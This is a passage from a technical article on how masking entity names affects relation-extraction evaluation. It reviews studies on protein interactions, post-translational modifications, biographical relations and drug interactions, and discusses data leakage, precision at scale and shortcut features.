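| F1, recurrent network | 71.7% | 58.7% |
| F1, convolutional network | 69.9% | 56.1% |

All three models lost 13 or 14 points when the researchers kept each document entirely in either the training data or the test data. With a random split, copies of one sentence about the "suppression of cell proliferation" appeared in both, with only the positions of PROTEIN and PROTEIN1 exchanged. Masking did not prevent this, and it probably raised the single-word similarity a little, since masked sentences share the same placeholders.

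The same study includes a test on finding gene names in text. Of the 6,331 names in the test set, 2,308 also appeared in training. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% for names that overlapped with the training data. It rose more with sentence similarity, from 81.1% on the test sentences least like the training text to 90.6% on those much more like it. Finding names is a different task from extracting relations between them, but the result suggests that repeated wording can inflate a score more than repeated names do.

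Rehana and colleagues avoided this kind of leakage by splitting their protein datasets by document. But the split doesn't control what is in a model's pretraining text. BioBERT's includes a large collection of PubMed abstracts, so BioBERT had probably already trained on many of AIMed's test documents with the names unmasked.

A model pretrained on an abstract doesn't see the annotators' labels, but it may learn the finding that the abstract reports. Testing on newer papers, as Ming and colleagues did, avoids documents the model saw in pretraining, but those papers can still state facts it saw elsewhere.

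### From a test set to 18 million abstracts

A later paper, *Large-scale protein-protein post-translational modification extraction* (Elangovan, Li and colleagues, 2022), shows how a masked classifier performed outside its test set. The team looked for pairs in which one protein chemically modifies another, for example by phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group. They built training labels by matching a database of known interactions to abstracts. They then masked the names of the two proteins in each pair, gave each of the other proteins its own numbered placeholder, and trained ten copies of BioBERT.

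On the test set, the combined model had 58% precision, 32% recall and an F1 of 41%. To find more reliable answers, the researchers kept only predictions in which the ten copies were confident and agreed closely. By their count, six of the 31 positive predictions passed, and all six were correct. Six predictions are too few to establish much, since a model with a true precision of 61% would get six in a row right about 5% of the time.

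The researchers then ran the model on 18 million PubMed abstracts. It produced 1.6 million predictions, of which 5,708 passed the confidence filter. They checked 83 of these by hand and found 28 correct, a precision of 33.7%.

Even this figure may be too high, because they sampled up to 30 predictions for each type of modification, although 5,654 of the 5,708 predictions concerned phosphorylation. Only 6 of the 30 phosphorylation predictions they checked were correct. Weighting each type by its share of the 5,708 predictions lowers the overall precision to about 20%.

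In 37 of the 53 wrong predictions, the abstract didn't describe the predicted relation between the two proteins. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "shallow features". It could pick out abstracts about phosphorylation but often couldn't identify which protein acted on which. One abstract reported that a mutation in the gene FLT3 leads to phosphorylation of its products, and also mentioned another protein, IL3. The model wrongly predicted a phosphorylation relation between IL3 and FLT3. Masking the protein names doesn't remove this shortcut, because the word "phosphorylation" stays visible.

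Part of the fall in precision could occur even if the model read new abstracts just as well. With recall r, a false positive rate f and a share p of pairs that truly have the relation,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

On the test set, recall (r) was 0.32 and the share of pairs with the relation (p) was 0.16. The model wrongly accepted 13 of 296 negative pairs, a false positive rate (f) of 0.044, so the formula gives the reported precision of 58%. If only 5% of the pairs in ordinary abstracts have the relation, the same r and f give a precision of 28%. This calculation covers the unfiltered predictions, but the same problem affects predictions filtered by confidence. A masked F1 from a dataset where interactions are common will therefore overstate performance on the wider literature, regardless of how the model uses names.

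BioBERT's pretraining data probably included most of the 18 million abstracts. If so, pretraining on a text was not enough to make the model extract relations from it correctly.

### New datasets with other annotation rules

*Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer between three datasets of biographical relations, such as place of birth and children. In TACRED-RE, professional annotators had corrected the most difficult labels. NYT contains newspaper sentences labelled automatically by matching them to facts in a database. Biographical contains Wikipedia sentences labelled by a similar, partly automatic process.

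The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa (a successor to BERT) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the names visible between markers. The table gives F1 averaged over relations. The scores on Biographical cover four shared relations, and the other scores cover six.

| Model and training data | Test on same dataset | Test on the other news dataset | Test on Biographical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NYT | 87% | 45% | 30% |
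| Llama, TACRED-RE | 82% | 62% | 69% |
| DeBERTa, NYT | 81% | 26% | 48% |
| DeBERTa, TACRED-RE | 72% | 53% | 62% |

Llama trained on NYT scored higher on its own dataset than any other model did on theirs, but it had the lowest score on Biographical. It also scored 45% on TACRED-RE, where the same Llama model scored 58% with no training examples. A high score within NYT was therefore not evidence that a model had learned to extract relations in general.

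Arzt and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to NYT's labels. Biographical shares more vocabulary with NYT than with TACRED-RE, yet the models trained on TACRED-RE did better on it. This suggests that label quality mattered more than shared vocabulary, though the evidence comes from only two training sets and one fine-tuning run for each model. TACRED-RE also has longer sentences and more pronouns, which may have prepared models trained on it for more varied text.

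One faulty NYT example shows why masking wouldn't solve the problem. The sentence reports that Henryk Tomaszewski died at his home in Warsaw, but the label gives Warsaw as his place of birth, presumably because the database did. With the name visible, a model could connect the label to a fact about Tomaszewski. With placeholders, it can learn only that "PERSON died at his home in LOCATION" expresses a place of birth. Masking could then teach the model a wrong rule that it would apply to everyone. Arzt and colleagues didn't test masking, so this is a prediction.

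Masking would not remove other differences between the datasets. In TACRED-RE, the negative label means that no relation exists, while Biographical's "Other" label covers both unrelated pairs and relations outside its list. A model that correctly finds one of those unlisted relations is marked wrong.

Protein datasets have the same problem. INRAE's annotators recorded even statements that an interaction was absent as interaction information, so a masked model trained on LLL could learn a rule that other annotators would reject. Tikk and colleagues' masked classifier did far worse on IEPA after training on other datasets, which is direct evidence that performance with masked names can transfer badly.

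### Relations the model has never met

Masking the words for a relation might help prepare a model for a new relation, which masking protein names can't do by itself. *GenPTM* (Bhowmik, Ross and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds which proteins have been chemically modified, and at which sites. The system turns "Acetylation of RXRalpha by p300" into "MODIFICATION of PROTEIN by p300", with markers around PROTEIN. A sentence about phosphorylation then looks much the same as one about acetylation.

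They trained a biomedical BERT model on five kinds of modification and tested the system on those five and eight others.

| Modifications in the test | F1, modified protein | F1, protein and site together |
|---|---|---|
| Five in the training data | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| Five other common ones | 91.1% | 96.8% |
| Three rare ones | 89.7% | 76.0% |

The system transferred well to modifications absent from its training data, but the masking had already removed most of what was new about them. The software identifies modification words from a list the researchers prepared, so the model has to recognise only one general relation. This approach works less well when the words are ambiguous or too varied to list. Bhowmik and colleagues left out methylation, which can happen to DNA as well as proteins, and glycosylation, which can be described in a great many ways.

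Some of the remaining errors reflect a familiar shortcut. For one type of modification, 7 of the 12 proteins that the system wrongly reported came from a single sentence listing the proteins that carry out the modification. The system marked all seven as modified.

Bhowmik and colleagues don't report results for a version of the system with the protein names visible, or for one that masks only the names, so their results show that the whole design generalises, but not how much masking the names contributed.

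### Hiding the evidence as well as the names

Hiding the intended evidence can show whether a model used it, which a score from masked names can't. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods to study drug interactions. Its models predict whether two drugs interact from facts in the prompt, such as the enzymes that process each drug. This is not relation extraction, because no sentence states the answer, but the same design would work for sentences.

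They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on pairs in which neither drug had appeared in the training interactions. They then replaced the drug names with placeholders, replaced every enzyme and other listed entity with the word ENTITY, or did both. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks an interacting pair above a pair with no recorded interaction. Guessing would give 50%. A "shared link" is an enzyme, transporter or target that connects the two drugs in the database.

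| Pairs | All visible | Names hidden | Entities hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| One drug changes the other's level, shared link | 87.8% | 89.3% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| One drug changes the other's level, no shared link | 60.2% | 55.7% | 60.6% | 55.3% |
| One drug changes the other's effect, shared link | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| One drug changes the other's effect, no shared link | 75.9% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 68.4% |

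The model depended mainly on the listed entities when the database supplied a link, and hiding the names hurt performance more when it didn't. Wang and Song similarly found that celebrities' names influenced one model's answers when the text gave no evidence.

Over all pairs, hiding the names lowered the score by 1.7 points when the entities were visible and by 3.1 points when they were hidden. The evidence had made up for part of the loss, so a test that hides only names can underestimate how much a model would rely on them when the evidence is weak.

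Replacing every entity with the same word also hides whether the two drugs share an enzyme. Numbered placeholders would keep that information, because ENTITY1 would stand for the same enzyme in both drugs' lists. Comparing the two kinds of placeholder would show whether the model needs the enzyme's identity or only the fact that the drugs share one.

The model was trained on unmasked prompts, so some of each drop in score may come from the unfamiliar input. Liang and colleagues checked this by leaving the text intact and blocking the model's final answer from drawing directly on certain words. For pairs with a shared link where one drug changes the other's level, blocking the entities lowered the score by 22 points, while blocking the names did not lower it. The drop is much larger than with masking, but the pattern is the same.

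They also replaced drug names with synonyms, which changes the spelling without making anything false. This changed 27% of the model's predictions when it was given only names, and 15% when it was also given the listed facts. A similar test for proteins could replace ERK2 with MAPK1. A changed answer would show that the model depended on the spelling, but an unchanged answer wouldn't rule out memory, because the model may have memorised the same facts under both names.

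For relation extraction, the evidence to hide is the wording that states the relation.

| | Relation word visible | Relation word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Names visible | GerE stimulates cotD transcription | GerE VERB cotD transcription |
| Names hidden | PROTEIN1 stimulates PROTEIN2 transcription | PROTEIN1 VERB PROTEIN2 transcription |

Suppose a model still predicts an interaction when the word "stimulates" is hidden. If it stops once the names are hidden too, it had been relying on the names. If it continues, it is either using remaining words such as "transcription" or is biased towards predicting an interaction. Testing it on non-interacting pairs as well would help distinguish these two explanations.
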